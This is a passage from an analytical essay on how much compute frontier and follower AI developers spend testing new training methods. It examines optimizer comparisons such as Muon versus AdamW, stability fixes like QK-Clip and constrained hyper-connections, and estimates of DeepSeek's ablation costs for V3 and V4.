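Copying also depends on someone else continuing to pay for discovery. Ho points out that if followers could avoid the cost of experiments entirely, leaders would have less reason to run them, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described for innovation in general. In Mansfield's sample, companies routinely developed new products even though others could copy them for about two-thirds of the cost. In most cases, they expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years.

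### Why copying may not close a tenfold gap

Ho accepts that ideas spread between companies but doubts that this can make up for having a tenth of the compute, partly because leaders copy too. They follow the academic literature and can study followers' open models, and researchers move in both directions between developers with more and less compute. A method that makes both sides twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

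That is correct once both sides have the method, but it leaves out the compute each side used to get it. A leader can skip an experiment only if somebody else has already done it. If some methods need tests that only leaders have enough compute to run, followers will rarely be the first to validate them, and most of the savings from copying those methods will go to followers. Leaders can still save compute by copying methods that followers were able to test, such as new designs whose gains are clear in smaller models.

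With a scale-dependent method, the leader also benefits more from using it, as Ho notes of the transformer. Suppose a leader and a follower with a tenth of its compute both adopt the invented method from the first section, at no cost and on the same day. The ratio of the two exponents there was 0.924, so the amounts of compute the old method would need to match their new models differ by a factor of

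10^(1/0.924) ≈ 12.

Measured by the old method, the gap has grown from tenfold to twelvefold, but the effect on the models is small. If β is 0.093, as before, the follower's reducible loss goes from 22 to 24 percent above the leader's. A method whose gain grew faster with compute would widen the gap more.

Copying also takes time. Ho estimates that even a follower who understood all of a new model's methods on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The leader would keep improving in the meantime. Working out missing details takes longer still, as the RoseTTAFold team found. But a follower that always needs six months to copy the leader's methods will stay about six months behind on methods. Whether its models fall further behind depends on how fast its compute grows.

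To gauge the benefits of copying, Ho cites a paper on research spillovers, the benefits that companies get from each other's research. It found that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. Ho doesn't think an effect of that size could offset a tenfold difference in compute, though he concedes that the measures aren't directly comparable. Market value is a very indirect guide to how much training compute a company saves. The spending of actual followers is more relevant, and Ho notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

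Ho expects distillation to help followers more than copying methods does, and guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Distillation and copying both mainly help a follower catch up. He argues that to overtake the leaders, a follower would have to find better methods or improve its data faster than they do, and would then have to spend compute on its own failed experiments.

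## Whether small experiments predict what works at large scale

If small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, a follower can find new methods itself and has less need to copy other developers. Otherwise, a new method stays unproven until a developer with far more compute tries it.

### How developers test an idea cheaply

A laboratory comparing a new method with an old one usually trains models with both at several small sizes, such as 10, 30 and 100 million parameters. At each size, it tunes each method's hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate. It then fits a scaling law to each method's best losses and compares the slopes to see whether the new method's gain grows with compute. Finally, it extends both curves to the size of the model it plans to build, and trains one larger model to check whether the loss matches the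 curve.

Gundlach and colleagues compared slopes in this way, using models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and found that transformers improve faster than LSTMs.

Small runs take very little compute. If the model and its training text grow at the same rate, compute grows with the square of the model's size. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), one run of a 1-billion-parameter model therefore takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

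But a laboratory may need hundreds of these runs. Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 random combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could see no scaling law in the losses. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The team thinks this explains why other researchers had found models below about 100 million parameters too unreliable for scaling laws.

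Trying 256 settings in full-scale training runs would be too expensive, so developers use small models to choose the settings for large ones, a practice known as hyperparameter transfer. They either rescale the model's calculations so that the best settings stay the same at every size, or find the best settings at several sizes and fit a curve to them. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They fitted formulas to the best settings from 12 combinations of model size and amount of text, with models of up to 520 million parameters, and used the formulas to choose settings for a model of 1.2 billion. To check the predictions, they did a full search at that size for AdamW, the standard optimizer. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best loss found in the search.

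Settings don't transfer nearly as well from one method to another. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW works best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, a similar optimizer, needs about 0.6. (Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large.) A laboratory that gave both optimizers the same value would compare a well-tuned method with a badly tuned one.

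Extending the curves to larger scales is the riskiest step. The hypothetical method from the first section had an exponent of 0.093, and its gain grew from 1.05 at 10^19 FLOP to 3 at 10^25. If a laboratory measures the gain at 10^19 correctly but gets the exponent wrong by 1 percent, it will forecast a gain of 2.6 or 3.4 at 10^25 FLOP and adopt the method either way. If its exponent is 10 percent too low, it will forecast a gain of 0.73 and reject a method that would have tripled its efficiency.

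Lourie and colleagues studied a real case of this problem by comparing transformers that put the normalization layers before each block of calculations ("pre-norm") with ones that put them after it ("post-norm"). Researchers had needed nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Their experiment tested 128 or more combinations of settings at each of three sizes, and took less compute than five runs of a 1-billion-parameter model. At 20 tokens per parameter, five such runs would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of a final run of 10^25 FLOP.

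Pre-norm did better at the sizes the team tested. Beyond those sizes, the forecast depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss. If they were, pre-norm stayed ahead, but if each had its own, post-norm eventually overtook it. The team chose pre-norm, partly because post-norm had been harder to tune at every size. The field had already settled on pre-norm, and the team knew this beforehand. A team that didn't know could have trusted the forecast that favored post-norm.

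### What past innovations took to develop

The catalogue of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 shows roughly how much compute researchers have used in practice. For each innovation, Barnett added up the estimated compute for every model trained in the original paper, including ablations. The total for the transformer was 4 × 10^19 FLOP. No total exceeds 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 percent of the compute Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

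Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently or divide it among more chips. Because the results are mathematically identical, researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that it still learns, but they may need a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing one method for splitting up a training run took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

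For the other 27, the compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year. Hardware prices fell by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028. The growth could mean that newer ideas need larger tests, or that researchers with more chips run larger experiments because they can. Barnett found that experiments used more compute where researchers had more hardware, which fits either explanation.

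Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under a limit on compute. About half would have fitted under a limit equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, and about half would also have fitted under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The figure of one half looks less reassuring for followers when broken down. If GPT-2 took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a common estimate, 19 of the 36 innovations fit under the limit. These include all nine that used negligible compute, so only 10 of the other 27 fit. None of the eight innovations from 2024 fits. The hardware result is also incomplete, because the catalogue has hardware figures for only 23 innovations and lacks them for nine of the eleven that used the most compute.

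Barnett's compute estimates leave out failed experiments, but they may also exceed what the discoveries required. The number of innovations that fit under the GPT-2 limit is not very sensitive to either error. It would be 15 of the 36 if every innovation needed ten times as much compute as Barnett estimates, and 25 if every one needed a tenth as much.

Leaving out later validation is a bigger problem for innovations that depend on scale. The catalogue does list one such validation as a separate entry, DeepSeek's test of fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to fill a gap in a text. OpenAI's experiments introducing the method took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's later validation took 8.6 × 10^22, about a third more.

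### Rankings that change with size

New optimizers are a good test of whether small experiments predict results at large scale, because researchers have proposed many of them based on results in small models. In several papers, researchers reported that their optimizer needed only half as much training as AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers at four model sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times as much training text as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

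They found that many of the comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had taken their settings from the recipe for OpenAI's GPT-3. In a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many of the new optimizers were supposed to provide. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast.

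Even this smaller advantage shrank as the models grew. To reach a given loss, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much text as the best optimizers at 130 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. The faster optimizers also do more arithmetic at each step, up to about 10 percent more in a good implementation, which could cancel most of the remaining gain. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of the best optimizers, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of text.

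A developer who tested only the smallest model would have overestimated these optimizers. But the experiments that showed the decline were also small. The largest run, with 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion tokens, took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than it took to train GPT-2.

The amount of training text can change which optimizer works best, separately from the size of the model. Muon was the best optimizer at up to four times the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Developers now train with far more text than that. Kimi K2, for instance, had more than 480 tokens per active parameter. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) therefore recommends testing a grid of model sizes and amounts of text, since a single scaling curve can suggest the wrong optimizer.

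Researchers' hardware can also affect how optimizers rank. In another comparison, Semenov and colleagues found that two other optimizers outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. Semenov's team appears to have used one to eight H100s, which suit small batches, and its most thorough tests used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. If this explanation is right, a laboratory with few chips may pick the optimizer that works best with small batches, even if it tunes everything carefully.

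The better choice about data can change with an even smaller increase in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times to repeat a small dataset during training. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model of 35 million parameters, but 24 were clearly better at 80 million. A laboratory that relied on the smaller model would have repeated the data too often in a model only 2.3 times larger. Testing both sizes would have shown the best number falling, and the laboratory could have allowed for that.

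A small test can also show no difference between two methods because it doesn't measure the skill on which they differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the benefit of Canon layers, an addition to a model's architecture, became visible only as the models grew. Even at 8 billion parameters, reasoning scores were close to random guessing, which hid many differences between architectures. The paper also suggests that new optimizers may seem to lose their advantage because standard benchmarks mostly measure skills that any reasonable optimizer teaches equally well. That could explain why Wen's team found no improvement in benchmark scores at 1.2 billion parameters, but not why the speed-ups shrank, because the team calculated those from the loss.

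### Muon, from speed contests to DeepSeek-V4

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. It attracted attention in public contests to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss in the least time. A run takes less than an hour on a machine with eight H100s, so people outside the large companies can take part.

AdamW decides separately how far to move each parameter. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It takes the adjustment that training calls for, M, and breaks it down as

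M = UΣV^T,

where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ contains the strength of the adjustment in each one. Muon then sets all the strengths to 1 and applies UV^T instead. This prevents a few strong directions from dominating what the model learns.

The Muon optimizer did much better than AdamW in small models, but nobody had shown that it worked in large ones. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) tried it at Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops Kimi, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. At first, its advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. Some of the parameters kept growing until they were too large for the number format to store precisely.

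To test a remedy, they trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with AdamW, with the original Muon, and with Muon plus weight decay. Each run took about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. The original Muon learned faster at first than the version with weight decay but ended with a higher loss, so a short test would have favoured the wrong version.

The team used algebra to work out another problem, which is that Muon moves each parameter less per step as matrices get wider. If the adjustment has A rows and B columns, with B the larger, the squares of all its entries add up to A after Muon sets the A strengths to 1. There are A × B entries, so the average square is 1/B and a typical entry is 1/√B. In a larger model with matrices four times as wide, each parameter therefore moves half as far per step. Moonshot corrected this by multiplying the adjustment by 0.2√B, which makes a typical entry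 0.2 at any width. That is close to the size of AdamW's adjustments, so a developer can switch to Muon and keep the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW.

With both corrections, Moonshot's scaling laws showed Muon matching AdamW with about 52 percent of the compute. The company then trained Moonlight, a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, the run took 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as all the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule. Because Moonshot released the model, the run also counts as execution. If Muon were in Barnett's catalogue, its entry would cover only the experiments that introduced it, not Moonlight.

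Moonshot's result is hard to reconcile with a later one from Wen's team, who found a gain of at most 1.4 and forecast that it would shrink to almost nothing at 7 billion parameters. Both teams fitted curves to results from fairly small models, yet their estimates differ by almost a factor of two. Differences in tuning probably explain some of this gap. Larger tests are more favourable to Muon than Wen's forecast. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the optimizers in two mixture-of-experts models, each trained with about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than eight times the compute at which Wen's team predicted Muon would fall behind. Muon matched or beat AdamW in both, and did better still with larger batches. But these models were trained on at least 125 tokens per active parameter, and Wen's team also found that Muon's advantage over AdamW grows with more text. The forecast may therefore be right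 for the case it covers but a poor guide to Muon's benefit in large models as developers actually train them.

While developing its next model, which was much larger, Moonshot ran into a problem that the loss curves hadn't predicted. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on that model, describes how the company first used Muon to train a medium-sized mixture of experts with 9 billion active parameters. The largest attention logits, the raw scores that determine how much each token draws on the others, quickly passed 1,000. Values that high usually destabilize training. The loss can jump suddenly, and sometimes the model stops learning.

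The team had seen this more often with Muon than with AdamW. They suspect Muon is more likely to strengthen an already strong direction because its updates are equally large in every direction. The logits come from multiplying two sets of parameters, the queries and the keys, so growth in one compounds growth in the other.

Their remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest logit in each attention head after every training step. If that logit is above a limit, QK-Clip shrinks the head's query and key parameters to bring it back down. With a limit of 100 and a logit of 400, for example, it halves both, which divides their product by four. The team tested this on a pair of models with 0.5 billion active parameters and found that it didn't raise the loss. They then trained Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any spikes in the loss. QK-Clip acted on 12.7 percent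 of the heads during the first 70,000 steps and on none after that.

The medium-sized test used little compute for what it revealed. With 9 billion active parameters, training on each trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2 percent of the compute for Kimi K2's final run. Without that test, the problem might have appeared partway through the final run.

DeepSeek then adopted Muon for most parameters in its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company chose it because the models learned faster and training was more stable. DeepSeek used Moonshot's weight decay and a similar correction for the size of the adjustments, so it too could reuse its AdamW learning rate. The follow-up report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a further improvement from applying Muon separately to each attention head. It notes that the teams behind GLM 5 and Kimi-K3 had also found that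 this worked better.

| Training run with Muon | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's weight-decay test, per run | 0.8 billion | 0.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^20 |
| Moonlight | 3 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

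Moonshot went from Moonlight to a final run about 29 times larger, with a medium-sized test in between. The commenter in an earlier section guessed that developers allow themselves a factor of up to 100, and this jump is within that range. DeepSeek's use of Muon in V4-Pro shows that the optimizer works at nearly 10^25 FLOP, but not how much compute it saves at that scale. To measure that, DeepSeek would have to train the model again with AdamW.

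### What small models can and can't reveal

Researchers can use small experiments to forecast how a model's loss will change with compute, as long as the curve is smooth and they have tuned both of the methods they are comparing well. Moonshot relied on such forecasts for some of Kimi K2's design. To decide how many attention heads to use, it trained models with between 1.2 × 10^20 and 9 × 10^20 FLOP. The final run used at least 3,300 times as much compute as any of these. Doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent at every budget, but it would have increased the compute needed to generate text by 83 percent for very long inputs, so Moonshot chose the smaller number. A small error in the forecast wouldn't have changed that decision.

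The same kind of forecast for Muon ranged from almost a twofold gain to none. So a lab can identify a large difference in slope with small tests, as Gundlach's team did with the transformer, but it needs bigger tests to be sure of a small difference.

Instability is harder to forecast because the loss curve can look normal until the loss suddenly jumps. DeepSeek had trained several large mixtures of experts before V4, yet it still encountered these jumps. Going back to an earlier saved version helped only for a while. The team traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One remedy caps the extreme values, and another has the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of its parameters. The second makes training about 20 percent slower while active, so the software turns it on only after a jump. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand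 why either remedy works, which makes it difficult to predict from a small model whether they will be enough for a larger one.

Small experiments can still help once researchers know that exploding logits are a danger, because they can track the largest logit and may see it rising before the loss is affected. But someone has to encounter the problem first, and in both of these cases that took a model with billions of active parameters.

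Hardware limits don't show up in small models either. Muon needs a whole matrix to calculate an adjustment, which is no problem for a model that fits on one chip, but large training runs normally split each matrix among many chips. *Dion* (2025) estimated that, in theory, Muon would add only 0.5 percent to the compute of a run the size of Llama 3's largest model. The software available at the time made many chips repeat the same calculation, so the real overhead would have been higher. DeepSeek had to write its own system for assigning whole matrices to chips, which used up to 10 percent more memory for most of the model outside the experts. Testing a solution like this takes many chips but not many operations, as with most of the nine innovations for which Barnett counted negligible compute.

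Changes can also interfere with each other. The usual way to control attention logits is to normalize the queries and keys. Moonshot couldn't do this in Kimi K2 because it had adopted DeepSeek's memory-saving attention design, which never fully reconstructs the keys when the model generates text, so it had to invent QK-Clip. DeepSeek-V4 uses a different attention design that allows normalization, so DeepSeek left QK-Clip out. In the hybrid models in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, which combine attention with Mamba layers, training went better when AdamW continued to handle one group of Mamba's parameters.

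A laboratory can look for some of these conflicts in small models, but ten changes make 45 pairs to test. Other conflicts appear only in models large enough to have the underlying problem. A developer who combines Muon with a new attention design can't assume that either company's solution will still work, and a model with 0.5 billion active parameters may never produce the logits needed to test this.

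## What DeepSeek's papers show about the cost of its experiments

DeepSeek's papers describe how it built its models in enough detail to estimate some of what it spent on testing new methods. Its best-known figure is the cost of training V3, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts at $5.576 million. That figure assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour for 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market.

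Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million GPU hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data. The $5.6 million is therefore the cost of execution, and the full cost of developing V3 would also include discovery.

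DeepSeek gave no total for the excluded work, but it described some of the experiments in enough detail to estimate their compute.

### The published ablations

DeepSeek tested three of V3's new components in models of two sizes. The smaller models had about 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active, and the larger ones had about 230 billion, 21 billion of them active. For each component, the team trained one model with it and one without it at each size.

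With multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. An extra module predicts the second token during training. DeepSeek can remove the module afterwards, so the finished model takes no more compute to run.

The new load-balancing method spreads work more evenly across the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. For example, if two experts score 0.70 and 0.66 for a token and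 their biases are -0.03 and +0.03, the router chooses the second expert, because its total is 0.69 and the first expert's is 0.67.

FP8 training does most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This saves memory and time, but it rounds more coarsely, and the errors could build up over a long training run.

The table lists estimates of the training compute for each test, calculated with the usual formula of 6 × active parameters × tokens. V3's final run, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by this formula.

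| Component | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP per run | Both runs, as a share of V3's final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction, small | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.9 × 10^22 | 1.2% |
| Multi-token prediction, large | 20.9 billion | 0.54 trillion | 6.8 × 10^22 | 4.1% |
| Load balancing, small | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.9 × 10^22 | 1.2% |
| Load balancing, large | 20.9 billion | 0.578 trillion | 7.2 × 10^22 | 4.4% |
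| FP8, small | about 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.9 × 10^22 | 1.2% |
| FP8, large | about 21 billion | about 0.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6.9% |
| Total | | | | 18.9% |

DeepSeek gives only approximate total sizes for the FP8 models, so those two rows use the active parameter counts from the other tests. The formula also leaves out the module for multi-token prediction. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that this module adds training time that DeepSeek's ablation doesn't account for.

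Together, the 12 runs used about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 19 percent as much as the final run. If all three comparisons shared a single baseline at each size, there were only eight runs, which used 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 13 percent. The higher figure is probably closer, because the small baselines for multi-token prediction and load balancing were probably different models. They trained on the same amount of text but scored 39.0 and 37.3 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark.

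At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, these experiments would take 360,000 to 500,000 H800 hours. They would cost $0.7 million to $1 million at DeepSeek's assumed price and take seven to ten days on the 2,048 chips it used for V3. The real cost was probably somewhat higher, since training with 16-bit numbers is slower.

The final run was 29 to 49 times as large as the large tests, which is within the factor of 100 that the commenter quoted earlier guessed. Testing each component, including baselines, took 5 to 8 percent of the compute of a final run. Real checks can therefore take much less compute than in the invented example about copying, where a follower that trained its own baselines needed 22 percent to check one idea.

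DeepSeek borrowed the idea of multi-token prediction from Gloeckle and colleagues, who published it in 2024. This may have spared DeepSeek the search for the idea, but DeepSeek still used about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to test it. That is nearly as much as it used on its own load-balancing method and more than DeepMind is estimated to have used on all the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule.

### Whether the tests had to be this large

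DeepSeek's new load-balancing method also lowered the loss in much smaller models, from 2.258 to 2.253 with 1 billion parameters and from 2.085 to 2.080 with 3 billion. In the larger tests, a related measure of loss fell from 0.727 to 0.724 and from 0.656 to 0.652. A laboratory that had only enough compute to train the small models would have chosen the same method, provided it trusted a difference of 0.005.

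DeepSeek also used the small models to help explain the result. The older penalty encourages an even split of work among the experts within each sequence of text. When DeepSeek applied a penalty across a whole batch instead, the loss matched that of the new method at both sizes. The advantage seems to come from letting experts specialize in some texts, as long as the work evens out over the batch.

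Multi-token prediction is a harder case because it hardly changed the loss. The 16-billion-parameter models both scored 0.729, and the large models scored 0.658 without it and 0.657 with it. A scaling law fitted to those losses would have shown no benefit. The benefit appeared in benchmark scores, and it varied with size:

| Benchmark | Change in the small model | Change in the large model |
|---|---|---|
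| HumanEval (programming) | +6.1 | +9.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +3.3 | -0.9 |

These scores are noisy. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so even a gain of 9.2 points is only about 15 more solved. The large test is good evidence that multi-token prediction does no serious harm at that size, but weak evidence of how much it helps.

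With FP8, DeepSeek mainly needed to know whether the lower precision would make the model worse. At both model sizes, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of that from 16-bit training. For a loss of about 2, that allows a difference of up to 0.005, which is as large as the improvement from the load-balancing method. DeepSeek accepted this risk because 8-bit arithmetic is faster. The number of operations stays the same, so a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP wouldn't show any benefit.

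DeepSeek also described a failed experiment. In FP8, groups of numbers share a scale factor, and DeepSeek normally used strips of 128 numbers for the signals that carry the error back through the network. It tried blocks of 128 by 128 because they would have been simpler to handle, but a 16-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 300 billion tokens diverged, meaning that its training broke down. DeepSeek suspects that a few tokens with extreme values reduced the precision of the others in their block. By the usual formula, the run took about 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.13 percent of the compute used for V3's final run.

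### Earlier models as tests

The V3 report has no new ablations of the model's two main designs because DeepSeek had already used them. One was DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts, which splits the model into many small experts, plus a few shared ones that process every token. Dai and colleagues introduced it in January 2024 with models of 2 billion, 16 billion and 145 billion parameters. They trained the 16-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. The largest model was a preliminary run on only 245 billion tokens, so it took about as much compute as the 16-billion-parameter one.

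DeepSeek-V2 followed in May 2024. It combined DeepSeekMoE with the other design, an attention method that saves memory by storing compressed keys and values. V2 had 21 billion active parameters and trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes both designs as thoroughly validated by V2.

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Relative to V3's final run |
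|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2.8 billion | 2 trillion | 3.4 × 10^22 | 1% |
| DeepSeekMoE 145B | 22.2 billion | 0.245 trillion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Sparse attention for V3.2 | 37 billion | 0.94 trillion | 2.1 × 10^23 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 76% |
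| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 295% |

Counting V2's training run as discovery for V3 would raise the 19 percent from the ablations to 50 percent. But people also used V2, and DeepSeek would presumably have trained something like it anyway, so the run can count as either discovery or execution, as with Chinchilla.

V3 used 3.2 times as much compute as V2, and V4-Pro used 3.0 times as much as V3. V2 and V3 were therefore tests of the designs their successors inherited, at about a third of the compute. These tests were much closer in scale to the final runs than any of the ablations, and DeepSeek also got products from them. A company that releases models regularly can learn a lot this way without setting aside compute for separate tests.

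However, it is hard to measure one component's effect by comparing whole models. *DeepSeek-V4* compares V4-Flash with V3.2 before post-training. V4-Flash does better on most benchmarks, although V3.2 leads on a few, such as MATH and the programming test BigCodeBench. V4-Flash also took less compute to pretrain than V3 alone. But DeepSeek had changed the attention design, the optimizer, the connections between layers and the training text, so the comparison can't show which of these helped.

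### Testing a change on a finished model

DeepSeek tried one major change, sparse attention, at full size without training a new model. Ordinary attention takes more work per token as the text gets longer. DeepSeek's version adds a small component called an indexer, which quickly scores the earlier tokens so that the main attention calculation uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores.

To add this to a model with V3's design, DeepSeek continued training an existing one. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the model's ordinary attention. Then it trained the whole model with sparse attention on 943.7 billion tokens. The main stage comes to

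6 × 37 billion × 943.7 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about a sixteenth of V3's final run. The actual figure was higher, because the formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. That work is substantial here, since DeepSeek trained on sequences of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek released the result as V3.2-Exp in September 2025 and the full V3.2 in December.

With continued training, a full-size test takes little enough compute to be practical, and any developer with a suitable open-weight model can use the same method. But it works only for changes that a trained model can adapt to. For example, it can't show how a different optimizer would have performed over a whole run. It also doesn't show how sparse attention would work in a model trained with it from an early stage.

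DeepSeek tested a bolder use of sparse attention in each of three successive models, and it released all three. It trained V4-Flash with ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens, then with sparse attention for most of the rest. V4-Pro had a longer stage of ordinary attention. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the next model no longer needed that stage.

### Hyper-connections

The best-documented test for V4 concerned the connections between layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, so the original signal passes through however many layers there are. Zhu and colleagues proposed a more flexible version, called hyper-connections, in 2024. It carries several streams of the signal side by side and lets each layer mix them:

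new X = B X + C F(A X).

X contains the streams, and F is the layer's usual calculation. A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. DeepSeek used four streams, which adds very little arithmetic.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reported that the mixing matrix B provided most of the benefit. In its ablation, B alone lowered the loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 for all three matrices. But B also caused the main problem, because a signal passing through many layers is multiplied by each layer's B in turn. If each made the signal 14 percent stronger, 60 layers would make it about 2,600 times stronger.

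The DeepSeek team saw something like this in a model with 27 billion parameters. The loss suddenly rose at around step 12,000, and the combined matrices amplified some signals up to about 3,000 times. To prevent this, the team required every entry of B to be zero or more and every row and column to add up to 1, so B can only average the streams. For example, with two streams, a matrix with 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere turns signals of 10 and 2 into 9.2 and 2.8, which still add up to 12. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so adding layers no longer makes the signal explode. DeepSeek's software only approximates the rule, and the largest amplification was about 1.6.

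| Model with 27 billion parameters | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary connections | 43.8 | 46.7 | 59.0 |
| Original hyper-connections | 48.9 | 53.2 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek's constrained version | 51.0 | 53.8 | 63.4 |

The original hyper-connections beat ordinary ones on all eight benchmarks the team reported, even though training had become unstable. A follower who looked only at the final scores could have adopted them and run into problems in a larger model. But the follower might not have needed a 27-billion-parameter model to see the danger, because anyone who knows that the matrices are multiplied together across layers can measure the amplification in a smaller model with enough layers.

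Xie and colleagues also trained models of 3 billion and 9 billion parameters. The constrained version's advantage shrank slightly as compute grew, so large models were not needed to detect the gain. In a separate test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. Even if every parameter had been used for every token, that run would have taken 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.2 percent of V4-Pro's compute.

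A generous estimate for one run of the 27-billion-parameter model is about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute it would have needed if it had used all its parameters for every token and trained on Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. V4-Pro's final run used about 110 times as much compute, while V3's final run used only 29 to 49 times as much as its large tests. DeepSeek probably didn't make the V4-Pro jump all at once. Xie and colleagues mention large-scale experiments inside the company that supported their conclusion, but give no sizes or results.

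### What DeepSeek tested for V4

*DeepSeek-V4* reports far fewer tests than the paper on its predecessor. It gives no figure for chip hours and no ablation table for the new attention design, which was a substantial change. Some layers compress every 4 tokens into one entry and then select the most relevant entries, while others compress every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, the second kind of layer uses fewer than 8,000 compressed entries.

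DeepSeek took several other components from elsewhere. Besides hyper-connections and Muon, V4 uses hash routing, a fixed rule for assigning each token to experts, in its first three expert layers. Roller and colleagues proposed hash routing in 2021. DeepSeek considered a new test of multi-token prediction unnecessary because it had already validated the method in V3.

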